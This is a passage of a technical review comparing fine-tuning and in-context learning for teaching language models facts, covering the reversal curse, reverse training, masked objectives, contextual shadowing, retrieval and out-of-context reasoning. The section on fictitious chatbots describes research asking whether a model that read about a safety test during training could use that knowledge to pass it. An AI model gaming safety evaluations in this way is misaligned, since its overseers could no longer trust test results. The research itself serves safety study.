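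So an asymmetry alone wouldn't make gradient descent unusual, but the asymmetry it produces is larger than the one seen in people. Someone who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may hesitate over the reversed question, but when GPT-3 was tested on reversed facts, it rated the right name no more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect this stark in people. However, the human studies mostly concern lists rather than facts about a person, so they aren't a close comparison.

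The model might also have drawn the reverse conclusion without producing it, because a language model predicts what people would write, which need not include everything that follows from what it has stored. But texts that state a fact in one order often state it in the other order too, so a model that had learned this pattern should at least have raised the probability of the reversed sentence.

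### Training on reversed text

The most direct fix is to show the model every fact in both orders, but that requires rewriting the documents. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, avoid this by reversing the text mechanically and training on both versions. The sentence about Barrington becomes something like "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", which isn't normal English, but the model learns it much as it would a second language. Because the title now comes first, the model learns to predict the name after it.

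The results depend a lot on how the program cuts the text before reversing it. Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model then has trouble producing the name in the usual order. In an artificial task with half the facts held out in reverse, word-by-word reversal reached 95.8% for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping names whole reached 100% for both. Cutting the text into random chunks also worked if the chunks could be as long as the names.

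On the invented celebrities, Llama-2 7B (2023) scored 0% on reversed questions after ordinary fine-tuning on facts with the name first. With reverse training, it scored 89.7% when names stayed whole and 99.0% with random chunks of up to 25 tokens. Reverse training helped less when the facts had the description first and the model had to produce a long description from a name. It then scored 4.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.0% with whole names and 70.0% with random chunks. An answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens, which is more lenient than the exact match used by Berglund and colleagues.

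Reversing the training text did not make every detail a usable cue on its own. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, reversing the text but keeping names whole, and then asked for each person's full name. The model got 99.0% right when given all six details about the person, but 0.0% when given only the birth date. The name comes at the end of the reversed biography, so the model links it to everything before it. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same thing for employers in ordinary biographies.

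Reverse training can also slightly lower benchmark performance. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens in both directions. The best of these averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for a model trained with the same compute on two trillion tokens in the normal direction. A model trained once on the same one trillion tokens in the normal direction averaged 47.5%. Reverse training is therefore attractive when text is scarce, but slightly worse than normal training when new text is plentiful.

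Training on reversed text improved recall of real facts. One model was trained mostly on word reversal, with names kept whole in 5% of the reversed text. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, it named the celebrity child in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the compute-matched model. Both scores are low, as expected for models of this size.

### Predicting a word from both sides

A model can also learn the reverse direction from unchanged text if it is trained to fill in the first part while that part is hidden. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a 2022 model that supports both ordinary next-token prediction and blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model predicts a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides. Predicting a hidden "Daphne Barrington" from "is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"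 trains the model to go from the title to the name.

After next-token training on statements about invented celebrities that put the name first, both sizes of GLM scored 0% in reverse. After blank infilling, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter version scored 74%. The model and the facts were the same each time, so the training objective must account for most of the difference.

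Llama doesn't normally let a token attend to later tokens, so Lv and colleagues removed this restriction during fine-tuning. Their method, BICO, treats a word three places ahead as if it were three places behind, so the distances stay familiar to the model. It hides 15% of the tokens, and on half the training steps it uses ordinary next-token prediction to preserve the model's ability to write. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68.3% for Llama-7B and 71.7% for Llama-13B. The models ran as usual at test time.

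BICO hardly improved the score when training put the description first, even though it raised the probability of the right description. It also helped only modestly outside the celebrity data. On school mathematics problems that gave the answer and asked for one of the starting numbers, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 6.5%.

Lv and colleagues trained Llama-7B on 100 Chinese-to-English translation examples and tested it on English to Chinese. The model scored 51% before training, 63% after next-token training and 69% after BICO, so next-token training helped in the untrained direction here. But Llama already had some ability in Chinese, and it may have learned only what form the answer should take.

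Filling in blanks helps with an ordinary reversed question, even though the hidden name comes before the title in training and after it in the question. Jeon and colleagues offer an explanation for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. In a one-layer version, the title adds to the name's score by an attention weight, which depends on their positions, multiplied by a stored link from the title to the name, which does not depend on position. Training with the title on the right strengthens the link, and the model can use the same link when the title is on the left, provided that it still attends to the title.

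They prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated under assumptions they acknowledge are idealized, and they report signs consistent with this in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. In the toy model's terms, hiding A while showing B adds the missing term u_b v_aᵀ.

### Two stored entries or one two-way fact

A masked model that answers in both directions might have learned one fact that it can use both ways, or two separate facts, one for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

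They compared three kinds of training: next-token prediction, masked language modelling and masked fine-tuning. In masked language modelling, the model predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. Masked fine-tuning works for ordinary models that process text from left to right. It puts a copy of the text with some words hidden in the context, then trains the model to predict the full text that follows.

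The researchers trained transformers from scratch on the smallest dataset, which had 1,000 entities and 20 relations. For the other datasets, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters, 2018) with masked language modelling and Gemma 3 4B (2025) with the other two methods. The training data showed many facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The tests used facts that had appeared in only one direction.

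Next-token prediction scored near 0% in reverse on every dataset. The table gives the results for the masked methods, and for a version of the training that never hid the source, which is the entity that comes first in the training sentence:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
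| Comparisons of nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between the two masked methods on the last two datasets may be due to the models, which were different. The last column is more informative. There, the models still saw the source in every training example and predicted hidden words from both sides, but they never had to produce the source. Seeing text in both directions was not enough to make the facts work in reverse.

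Training a model to predict the source wasn't always enough for it to learn the fact in reverse. On the simple facts, masked fine-tuning gave some reverse accuracy as long as it hid the source some of the time, but masked language modelling worked reliably only when it hid both the source and the target.

In a related test, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B" while hiding only A and the relation. The model then scored 0% at completing "A >", even though this prompt kept the trained order and B had been visible throughout training.

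They then compared activity in the successful models' feed-forward layers just before the model answered. If a model stored each fact once, for both directions, its activity for the forward question should have been closer to its activity for the reverse question than to its activity for unrelated facts. Across 20 facts, the forward and reverse activity stayed far apart. In the masked language model, the reverse fact was about as distant as an unrelated one.

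Even if a model represents a fact and its reverse far apart, the same shift might turn every forward fact into its reverse. To check this, the researchers subtracted the model's activity for each reverse fact from its activity for the forward fact, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't tell reversals from differences between unrelated facts. For masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same source.

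Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods probably store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries. This fits the toy model and the analysis by Jeon and colleagues, where the link from A to B and the link from B to A are different numbers in the weights. But the probes are not conclusive, because a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured the activity when the model was about to produce two different answers, so we should expect some distance between the two directions even if both draw on a shared record in an earlier layer.

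The models had learned more than that A and B go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They gave the source only when the wording called for it. Judged by behaviour alone, the models can use a fact in reverse, and Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that how a model stores the fact is partly a question of implementation.

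The stronger result for fine-tuning in practice is that the models learned to produce only what training had made them predict. Many developers fine-tune on questions and answers but compute the loss only on the answers, which stops the model from repeating the question. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that the model may then be unable to give the content of the questions as answers. For example, if a company trains a model this way to say what each of its products does, the model may not be able to name a product from its description.

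## What happens when the same facts go into context and into weights?

Most of the reversal experiments tested fine-tuning alone. When researchers compare the two methods on the same facts and questions, in-context learning usually does better if the model has to derive the answer. Its advantage depends on the kind of question and the size of the model. Fine-tuning can do as well, and sometimes better, if the training text includes conclusions that a model has already drawn in context.

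### Celebrities, nonsense words and syllogisms

Lampinen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They fine-tuned it separately on several datasets, generally for 200 to 1,000 steps. For in-context learning, they put the dataset's documents into the prompt and told the model to use them. On the simpler datasets, they also tested the model without fine-tuning or documents. It scored close to chance, so it couldn't have known or guessed the answers.

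One test used the invented celebrities from "The Reversal Curse". The training documents gave the name before the description for one group of celebrities and used both orders for another. The model then had to match descriptions from the name-first group to the right name out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was nearly always right with the dataset in context but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning, far worse than guessing.

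The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because its training data showed some celebrities in both orders, name first and description first, which made it more likely to predict their names after any description. Without that preference, a model that hadn't learned to get from a description to a name should have scored about 25%. The gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning on this test therefore overstates the difference in what the model had learned.

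In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning on nonsense facts, but by a smaller margin. The dataset had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten training examples with different opening phrases. The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The nonsense words may explain the smaller margin, since the in-context score also dropped sharply when the celebrities had nonsense names.

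The third dataset had 69 syllogisms. A training example might read "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test named yomp and troff and compared the probabilities of six statements about them, using "all", "some" or "no" in either direction. In-context learning scored far higher than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also beat chance, possibly without any logic. Training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" can make "All X include Z" more likely just because the words become associated. This shortcut gives wrong answers for most kinds of syllogism. For example, if some X include Y and some Y include Z, nothing follows about X and Z.

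### A hierarchy of 110 categories

These datasets consist of separate facts, but facts in the real world are connected. Lampinen and colleagues therefore built the nonsense version of an animal and object hierarchy described earlier, with 110 categories. They spread its facts over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents and added some questions and answers to keep fine-tuning from damaging the model's ability to answer questions. The wrong options were hard to rule out. If the right answer was "gruds are rony", a wrong one might be "gruds are zept", where "zept" is true of some other category.

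The results varied by type of question:

| Type of question | Example, in real words | In-context learning compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The text says that dogs are a type of mammal, and the question puts this in other words | Somewhat better |
| Reversal | The text says that dogs are a type of mammal, and the question is whether mammals include dogs | Clearly better |
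| Syllogism | The text says that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and the question is whether dogs are warm-blooded | Clearly better |
| Held-out category | The text says only that dogs are mammals, and the question is about anything that follows | Barely better |

Plain fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, unlike on the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues think the rest of the hierarchy helped. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" has to judge "eagles are a type of bird". If it has also trained on "eagles have wings", it can connect eagles with birds through their wings and answer correctly without having stored the reversed fact. This qualifies the reversal curse, since most real facts come with related facts like this and the invented celebrities have almost none.

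Held-out categories were hard for both in-context learning and fine-tuning. The model has only one sentence to work from and must combine it with everything the documents say about the larger category. In-context learning may also have been at a disadvantage because the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents. If only a few documents mentioned the category, the sample could easily have missed them all.

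The advantage of in-context learning also depended on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than plain fine-tuning on some types of question, including syllogisms.

A more exploratory test used a procedure instead of facts. The researchers invented "derivatoids", which resemble derivatives but follow made-up rules (35ˣ becomes x³⁵, and "sin" becomes "meep"). In-context learning did better with few examples. Its score hardly changed as examples were added, while the score after fine-tuning kept rising.

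### Training on conclusions drawn in context

If a model draws more conclusions from a text in its context than from fine-tuning on the same text, it can write those conclusions down for use as training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. They had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also gave "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole dataset into the context and asked the model for everything that followed from one particular document combined with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original documents plus the new text.

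This kind of synthetic augmentation brought fine-tuning close to the in-context score on the celebrities. With it, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on the nonsense reversals, the syllogisms and much of the hierarchy. The augmentation even improved answers to simple rephrasings. Every added sentence followed from the originals, so the extra computation added no new information but made the existing information easier to use.

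However, the researchers scored answers by their probability, so the in-context model had to answer without writing anything first. The augmented model had trained on conclusions that a model had worked out at length beforehand. Letting the in-context model write out its reasoning might have closed the gap. A model reading the text in context drew the conclusions used for training, and gradient descent only stored them.

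Some augmentation may help only while the model is answering. For the derivatoids, the researchers added a short note to each training answer, such as "This looks like a Exponential function multiplied by a Trigonometric function." This improved fine-tuning on eight examples when the note came before the answer but not when it came after. The model probably benefited from writing the note before answering, rather than from storing the procedure better.

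Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Gemini models. They still expect the results to carry over, because other researchers have found the same strengths and weaknesses separately in several models.

### News items and their consequences

Nonsense words keep a model from relying on prior knowledge, but people usually want it to learn new facts about subjects its training already covered. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 plausible news items for *New News*, with five multiple-choice questions about each. The items cover mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events. One defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to calculate the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another reports that an astrophysicist has found an alien signal in Morse code, and one question about it is "Are we alone in the universe?"

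They tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, at six sizes. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, and each question was asked five times with the options reshuffled. The results depended on size:

- At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the models struggled even with the news in their context.
- From 3 to 32 billion parameters, they answered well with the news in context and poorly after plain fine-tuning.

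The fine-tuning results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours fine-tuning. By the end of training, accuracy with plain fine-tuning had almost always fallen to zero. That is well below what random guessing would give, so many of these models had probably stopped answering in the required form.

Plain fine-tuning was a weak baseline, though. The model trained on 1,024 short conversations per news item, in which a user asked about the topic and the reply gave the news. The requests and the openings of the replies varied, but the news itself always had the same wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that training on a single wording of a fact leaves a model unable to answer questions about it.

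Park and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of training text written by the model: paraphrases of the news, paragraphs about its implications, and questions with answers. For the last kind, which they call Self-QA, the model read the news and wrote ten questions about it. In a separate conversation, it answered each question with the news in its context, under instructions to reason step by step and act as if it already knew the news. The training data contained the questions and answers but not the news.

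Self-QA worked best, bringing the larger models almost up to their in-context accuracy on mathematics and coding, but a gap remained in the other areas. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference. A question about addiplication names the concept to recall, so the model can write down the definition and apply it. But "Are we alone in the universe?" doesn't mention the astrophysicist, and the model has learned another answer from many other texts.

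To test whether larger models gained more because they wrote better training data, Park and colleagues trained every size of model on data written by every other size. Success required both a capable enough model and good enough data. A strong model trained on a weaker model's questions and answers could still outperform the weaker model. On the mathematics items, models of 3 billion parameters or more reached about the same accuracy for the same training compute. Larger models use more compute per example, so they must have needed fewer examples. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

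### Contextual shadowing

When Park and colleagues trained the model on the same questions and answers but put the news in front of each question, it learned almost nothing that it could use without the news. They call this effect contextual shadowing and found it at every model size and with all three kinds of training text.

The arithmetic of a gradient step explains why. The push on an answer's score shrinks as the model's probability for that answer approaches one. Take the addiplication question, with made-up probabilities:

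| Training example | p(28) | Loss | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| News, then question | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the news is in context, the model can already infer the answer, so there is little error to correct and the training signal is 49 times weaker. The remaining signal can reduce the error by making the model better at using the news in context, which doesn't help when the news is absent at test time. The model still trains on the news sentence itself, but that is plain fine-tuning, which had already failed.

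Ordinary documents have this problem too. When a textbook defines a term and then uses it for several pages, having the definition in context makes the later pages easier to predict. A model trained on the whole chapter may therefore store less of the later material than if it were trained on the same sentences separately.

Lampinen and colleagues found signs of the same thing in the hierarchy. Fine-tuning improved when they split augmented documents into sentences and trained on each one separately. When a document states a fact in several ways, the model can predict the later versions from the first. Splitting unaugmented documents sometimes made results worse, presumably because there were few restatements to separate and the sentences lost their surrounding text.

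Park and colleagues also found that in most runs, as a model got better at answering from its weights, it got worse at answering with the news in context, though it often recovered with further training. They don't know the cause.

### Learning for the task at hand

In *Latent learning*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that the weights retain less of a text than the context makes available because gradient descent stores information in the form that the training task used. The title comes from experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered past food and water in a maze without stopping. When they were later put in the same maze hungry, they ran straight to the food, which showed that they had learned its location when they had no use for it.

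In their account, a training example has three parts: some text x, a task cue t such as a question, and the right output for that text and cue. Training makes the output more likely when the cue appears again, even without the text. The same text could also answer another cue, t′. The model may be able to handle t′ with the text in context, but it fails without the text because nothing in training made it connect t′ to the answer.

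For a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach?", the account predicts:

| Question | With the sentence in context | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

The bottom right cell tests latent generalization, which means using stored knowledge to answer a question that the training text implied but did not pose. On this account, the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem that also includes facts learned in one language and needed in another. This also fits the news experiments, where training on questions and answers worked better than training on paraphrases.

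However, it applies only when the new task is "sufficiently different" from the trained one, and Lampinen and colleagues don't say how to measure that difference. This makes it more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for predicting one. They call it a sketch and point out that ordinary text doesn't divide neatly into information and tasks.

### Codebooks, reversals and mazes

Their clearest experiment uses invented codes. They trained a small transformer from scratch on documents about 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 input symbols with symbols from a set of 128. Some documents list all the replacements in a codebook, some show a message and its coded version, and some do both. For certain codebooks, a few replacements appear in the lists but never in a coded message. To test the model, they gave it only the codebook's name and had it encode a message made up entirely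 of the input symbols for those replacements.

The model scored close to zero. Yet it could recite the codebook, including the replacements in question, and encode with them when the list was in its context. So it had stored the information and had the skill, but couldn't use them together. A lack of attention to the lists can't explain this, because the model had trained on predicting every symbol in them.

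Reversals gave the same result. The training data contained 20,000 forward facts and the reverse of all but 200 of them, and about one document in eight showed a fact in both directions. Despite this evidence that the relations could be reversed, the model almost never answered questions about the 200 missing reversals correctly.

A larger version of the animal hierarchy, with 1,100 categories and 64 answer options, shows when knowledge trained into weights does generalize. In one version, a model could often find the answer by association, because similar categories have similar properties. For example, a model that learns that birds have wings and that eagles resemble other birds can guess that eagles have wings. Models did well on reversals in this version without special help. Scores fell when the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy, which made association less useful.

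The problem can also occur without language. The researchers trained agents to find objects in grid mazes, where an agent sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it. Each maze had 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals in training. The agent passed the other five many times without having to go to them. When one of those five became the goal, the agent did much worse than on the trained objects. This happened both when it learned from rewards, using images, and when it learned by imitating the best routes, using text. It still scored above zero on the five objects, partly because an agent can come across an object by exploring.

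### What retrieval adds

If the weights hold information in the wrong form, putting the original text back into context should help. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by adding earlier documents to the model's context during both training and testing. In most of the experiments, they added three to seven documents, including at least one relevant document and some irrelevant ones.

The model with retrieval did very well on the codebook and reversal questions that the model without it had failed. Retrieval helped less on the hierarchy and in the mazes, where scores for held-out objects stayed far below those for trained ones. Larger training batches didn't produce the same gains, and retrieving only irrelevant documents barely helped, so the gains did not come simply from processing more text.

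However, the experiment shows what a model could do with perfect (oracle) retrieval, because the experimenters' program always supplied the relevant document. A real system has to find that document from the question alone, and the experiment doesn't measure how often it would succeed. The models were also small and lacked a language model's long pretraining.

The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. When the researchers removed the training documents that showed a fact in both directions, the score on held-out reversals dropped to about 12%, even with oracle retrieval. Removing the equivalent documents from the codebook data left a score of about 6%. Predicting one part of a document from another had apparently taught the model to use its context in general. The model learned this skill through gradient descent, so retrieval worked partly because of training.

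Augmentation requires someone to guess which questions will come up and write extra training text before anyone asks them. Retrieval keeps the original text and leaves the work until a question arrives, but it fails if the search doesn't find the relevant text.

### A study in which fine-tuning wins

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, report the opposite result. They first train a model to memorize pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After up to 20 passes over 100 such pairs, they fine-tune the model on ordinary questions and answers about some of them, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" and "Cody Ross". The model learns that [X] stands for "mother" and can then answer questions about the remaining pairs.

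The second stage needs very little data. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, memorized 100 pairs for each of five relations. It then trained for one pass on half of them, with a single wording of the question for each relation. Its accuracy on new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. For the relation linking books to their authors, training on a single pair in the second stage gave about 75% accuracy. The benefit carried over to questions in other languages, as long as the names stayed in English.

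Wu and colleagues compared their method with putting the fact in the prompt. Their method did better on new wordings and gave the right name a higher probability. It also distinguished better between relevant and irrelevant prompts. With the fact in context, the small model gave "Cody Ross" a high probability even after "Gene Finley" and some small talk about the weather, as if it were copying the name that had followed earlier, regardless of the question.

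This is a fair criticism of how a small model uses its context, but the comparison doesn't isolate knowledge of the facts. The second stage also teaches the model to answer a question immediately with a name, which raises the probability of the exact answer even if the model knows the fact no better than before. A model given the fact in context may start its answer with other words.

When the question required more than recall, the result turned around:

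| Question | Memorizing, then fine-tuning | Facts in context |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 26% | 100% |
| Combining two facts | 36% | 95% |

Fine-tuning had an advantage on the reversals because the second stage trained the model on the reverse of some pairs. The improvement on combined facts is also less reliable than it looks. Accuracy was 14% after 0, 5, 10 and 15 passes of memorizing and rose to 36% only after 20. When the model had to choose from 100 options instead, accuracy rose from 8% to 16%.

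### Equal scores, different learning

In-context learning and fine-tuning can also reach the same score by learning different things. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, pairs of whole numbers below 100, each with one of two made-up labels. If the pairs are plotted as points, a straight line separates the two labels, and the model has to learn where that line is. Both methods used the same examples in the same order, up to 200 for each label.

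Accuracy was similar for in-context learning and fine-tuning, and rose at a similar speed. But with few examples, in-context learning tended to extend a label to other points that shared a number with an example. It was also biased towards a diagonal boundary between the labels, as if the task were to say which number was larger. When the true boundary ran at 30 degrees, its answers fitted a steeper line, and when it ran at 60 degrees, a shallower one. Fine-tuning was less biased towards the diagonal.

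In-context learning was also sensitive to the order of the examples. When the two labels alternated in the prompt, the model continued the pattern, giving every new pair the same label and ignoring the numbers. More complicated patterns had little or no effect. In all these cases, what the model learned in pretraining seems to have influenced how it interpreted the examples.

Fine-tuning made the model's internal representations of pairs with the same label more similar and moved the two labels further apart, which erased much of the difference between individual pairs. In-context learning preserved more of that difference. LoRA reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. The same contrast between fine-tuning and in-context learning appeared in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model.

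This would fit the task-cue account, since a model that discards information irrelevant to its current task has less information to use when the task changes. However, the evidence is only correlational, and Confavreux and colleagues did not test whether the collapse causes worse generalization. Sorting number pairs is also very different from learning facts.

### Why the studies disagree

The differences between the studies account for much of the disagreement:

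| Study | Model | What the test requires | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reversals and syllogisms | In-context learning |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | Syllogisms in the hierarchy | Fine-tuning |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Consequences of news | In-context learning |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Recall in new wordings | Fine-tuning |
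| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reversals and combined facts | In-context learning |
| Confavreux and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Sorting number pairs | About equal |

The type of question matters most. Wu and colleagues got both results from one model and one set of facts by asking for recall in one test and a conclusion in another. Fine-tuning also does better when the training text already poses the kind of question the test will ask. Wu and colleagues' second stage included such questions, while plain fine-tuning in the news experiments used text that only repeated the news.

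Model size matters too, because in-context learning only helps a model that can process text well. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model reversed facts perfectly when they came just before the question. The amount of text in the context probably also matters. Wu and colleagues supplied only the facts needed, whereas Lampinen and colleagues supplied a whole dataset or a large sample of it. More text leaves more room for interference, so a small model that can use a fact from one sentence may fail to do so among hundreds.

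The scoring method can also change whether in-context learning or fine-tuning looks better. Park and colleagues avoided comparing the probabilities of answers, the method used for Gemini, because they think it partly measures how familiar a string of words is to the model. Fine-tuning makes the strings in its training text more familiar, which can raise its score if the right answer resembles them and lower it if a wrong answer does, as happened with the celebrities' names. Letting the model reason before it answers avoids some of this effect and, with either method, lets the model work out answers it hasn't stored.

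## Can weight updates teach conclusions that no training document states?

In the comparisons on identical facts, fine-tuning mostly did worse than in-context learning when the answer followed from a sentence or two of the training text. Yet fine-tuned models can sometimes infer conclusions that no training document states and that only many documents together support, without writing out the steps. This out-of-context reasoning works best when the model already learned the concept it must infer, such as Paris, in pretraining. It fails almost completely when the model must link two facts it learned separately in fine-tuning.

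### Fictitious chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model that had read about a safety test during training could later use that knowledge to pass it. As a simple stand-in, they invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. The training text contained no examples of these chatbots answering questions. The researchers gave each model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would.

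The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored at most 6% after fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2% before. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. The score rose to 17% when they replaced the copies with 300 rewordings by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Adding examples of other chatbots at work didn't help without the rewordings. Allen-Zhu and Li had also found that their biographies needed varied wording, but here the model had to act on the fact as well as recall it.

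Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder and improved with model size in both GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 (2023). Some of that improvement came from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, since small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". One set of training documents linked the company Latent to Pangolin, and another linked Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9% across the seven chatbots, but with one of the prompts, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

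Another experiment tested whether GPT-3 could infer which of two invented news outlets was more reliable, which no training document stated. The outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. When these descriptions matched TechNews for 75% of the 40 chatbots, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. When they matched each outlet half the time, it gave the TechNews version for 60%. The model had learned which outlet to trust, although the test only required it to recall the better description, not act on it.

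### An unknown city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used only indirect evidence as training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with codenames. "City 50337", for example, stands for Paris. One training document gives its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which would fit London about as well, so the model can identify the city only by combining documents. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of each place, because a few short distances would reveal the answer. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized in pretraining.

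Ten models each trained for one pass on about 25,000 examples, or 5,000 per city. When asked which city a codename stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked about local food, which the training data never mentioned, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, with wrong options drawn from neighbouring countries.

A model might often answer "Paris" regardless of the question, so Treutlein and colleagues also measured how likely it was to give the same answer when asked about the other codenames. The models clearly beat this baseline. They were weaker at predicting distances. Their average error was 283 km for faraway cities, and they did worse on cities closer than any in the training data.

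### Coins and functions

In another task, each training document showed the outcome of flipping a named coin, and the model then had to state the coin's bias. A rough calculation shows how much evidence this takes. After n flips, the standard error of the share of heads is about √(0.75 × 0.25/n). To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, the midpoint must lie 1.28 standard errors from each:

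0.05 = 1.28 × √(0.1875/n), so n ≈ 123

Treutlein and colleagues estimated that identifying the coin's bias takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer 0.8 a higher probability than models trained on other coins did, and the researchers used these probabilities to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by coin. The weights had absorbed evidence from over a hundred flips, even though the models were often wrong when asked for the bias directly.

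The functions task used 19 simple functions with random names such as "rkadzu". Each document gave one input and its output, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by 3 and rounds down. After fine-tuning on these documents, GPT-3.5 could write a Python definition for most of the simple functions, including x + 883, even though such a large constant was probably rare in its earlier training data. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

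The model could also work backwards from an output to its input. The researchers think it avoided the reversal curse because it had already learned to invert functions during pretraining. Applying one learned function to the output of another was harder. Even after practice with other functions, the model beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

Models seem to learn an unstated conclusion better when they have a name to attach it to. When the researchers removed the names and drew each document from one of two hidden functions, GPT-3.5 identified the pair from a list of five more often than the baseline, but still did poorly.

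### The same evidence in context

Treutlein and colleagues also put the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions. In-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on every task. It essentially failed on the cities, the coins, and a task about the hidden values of true-or-false variables. With the celebrities and syllogisms, in-context learning had done better than fine-tuning.

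However, the comparison was not matched for data. Fine-tuning used thousands of documents for each question, while the prompt held at most 200. More documents in the prompt might not have closed the gap, since going from 10 to 200 barely helped. The ban on written reasoning probably mattered more. GPT-3.5 had to answer without writing out steps such as counting the heads in a list of coin flips or working out a location from three distances. GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests, and the researchers did not try to tune the prompts.

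So the result doesn't show how fine-tuning would compare with having a current model reason at length over the same documents. It does show that fine-tuning is good at combining information from many documents. Thousands of them can each adjust the same weights a little, whereas a model that answers without reasoning first has to combine everything in its context within a fixed number of layers.

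Treutlein and colleagues stress that the ability is unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the prompt, and GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 on all four tasks that both were tested on.

### When does the model reach the conclusion?

A model that names Paris may have inferred the city during training, or training may have stored only the distances in its weights, so that the model infers the city when someone asks.

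Treutlein and colleagues think the model forms the conclusion during training. GPT-3.5 couldn't infer the city from documents in its prompt, so they argue that it is unlikely to recall the same documents from its weights and infer the city from those. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because the model may have failed in context for some other reason, such as the unfamiliar format of a long list.

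Better evidence comes from looking inside a model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's 2025 model Gemma 3 12B on the city and function tasks. They added a third task, in which a model trained to choose risky options must then describe its own attitude to risk. They applied LoRA to a single layer, where it can in principle add a different vector to the activations at every token.

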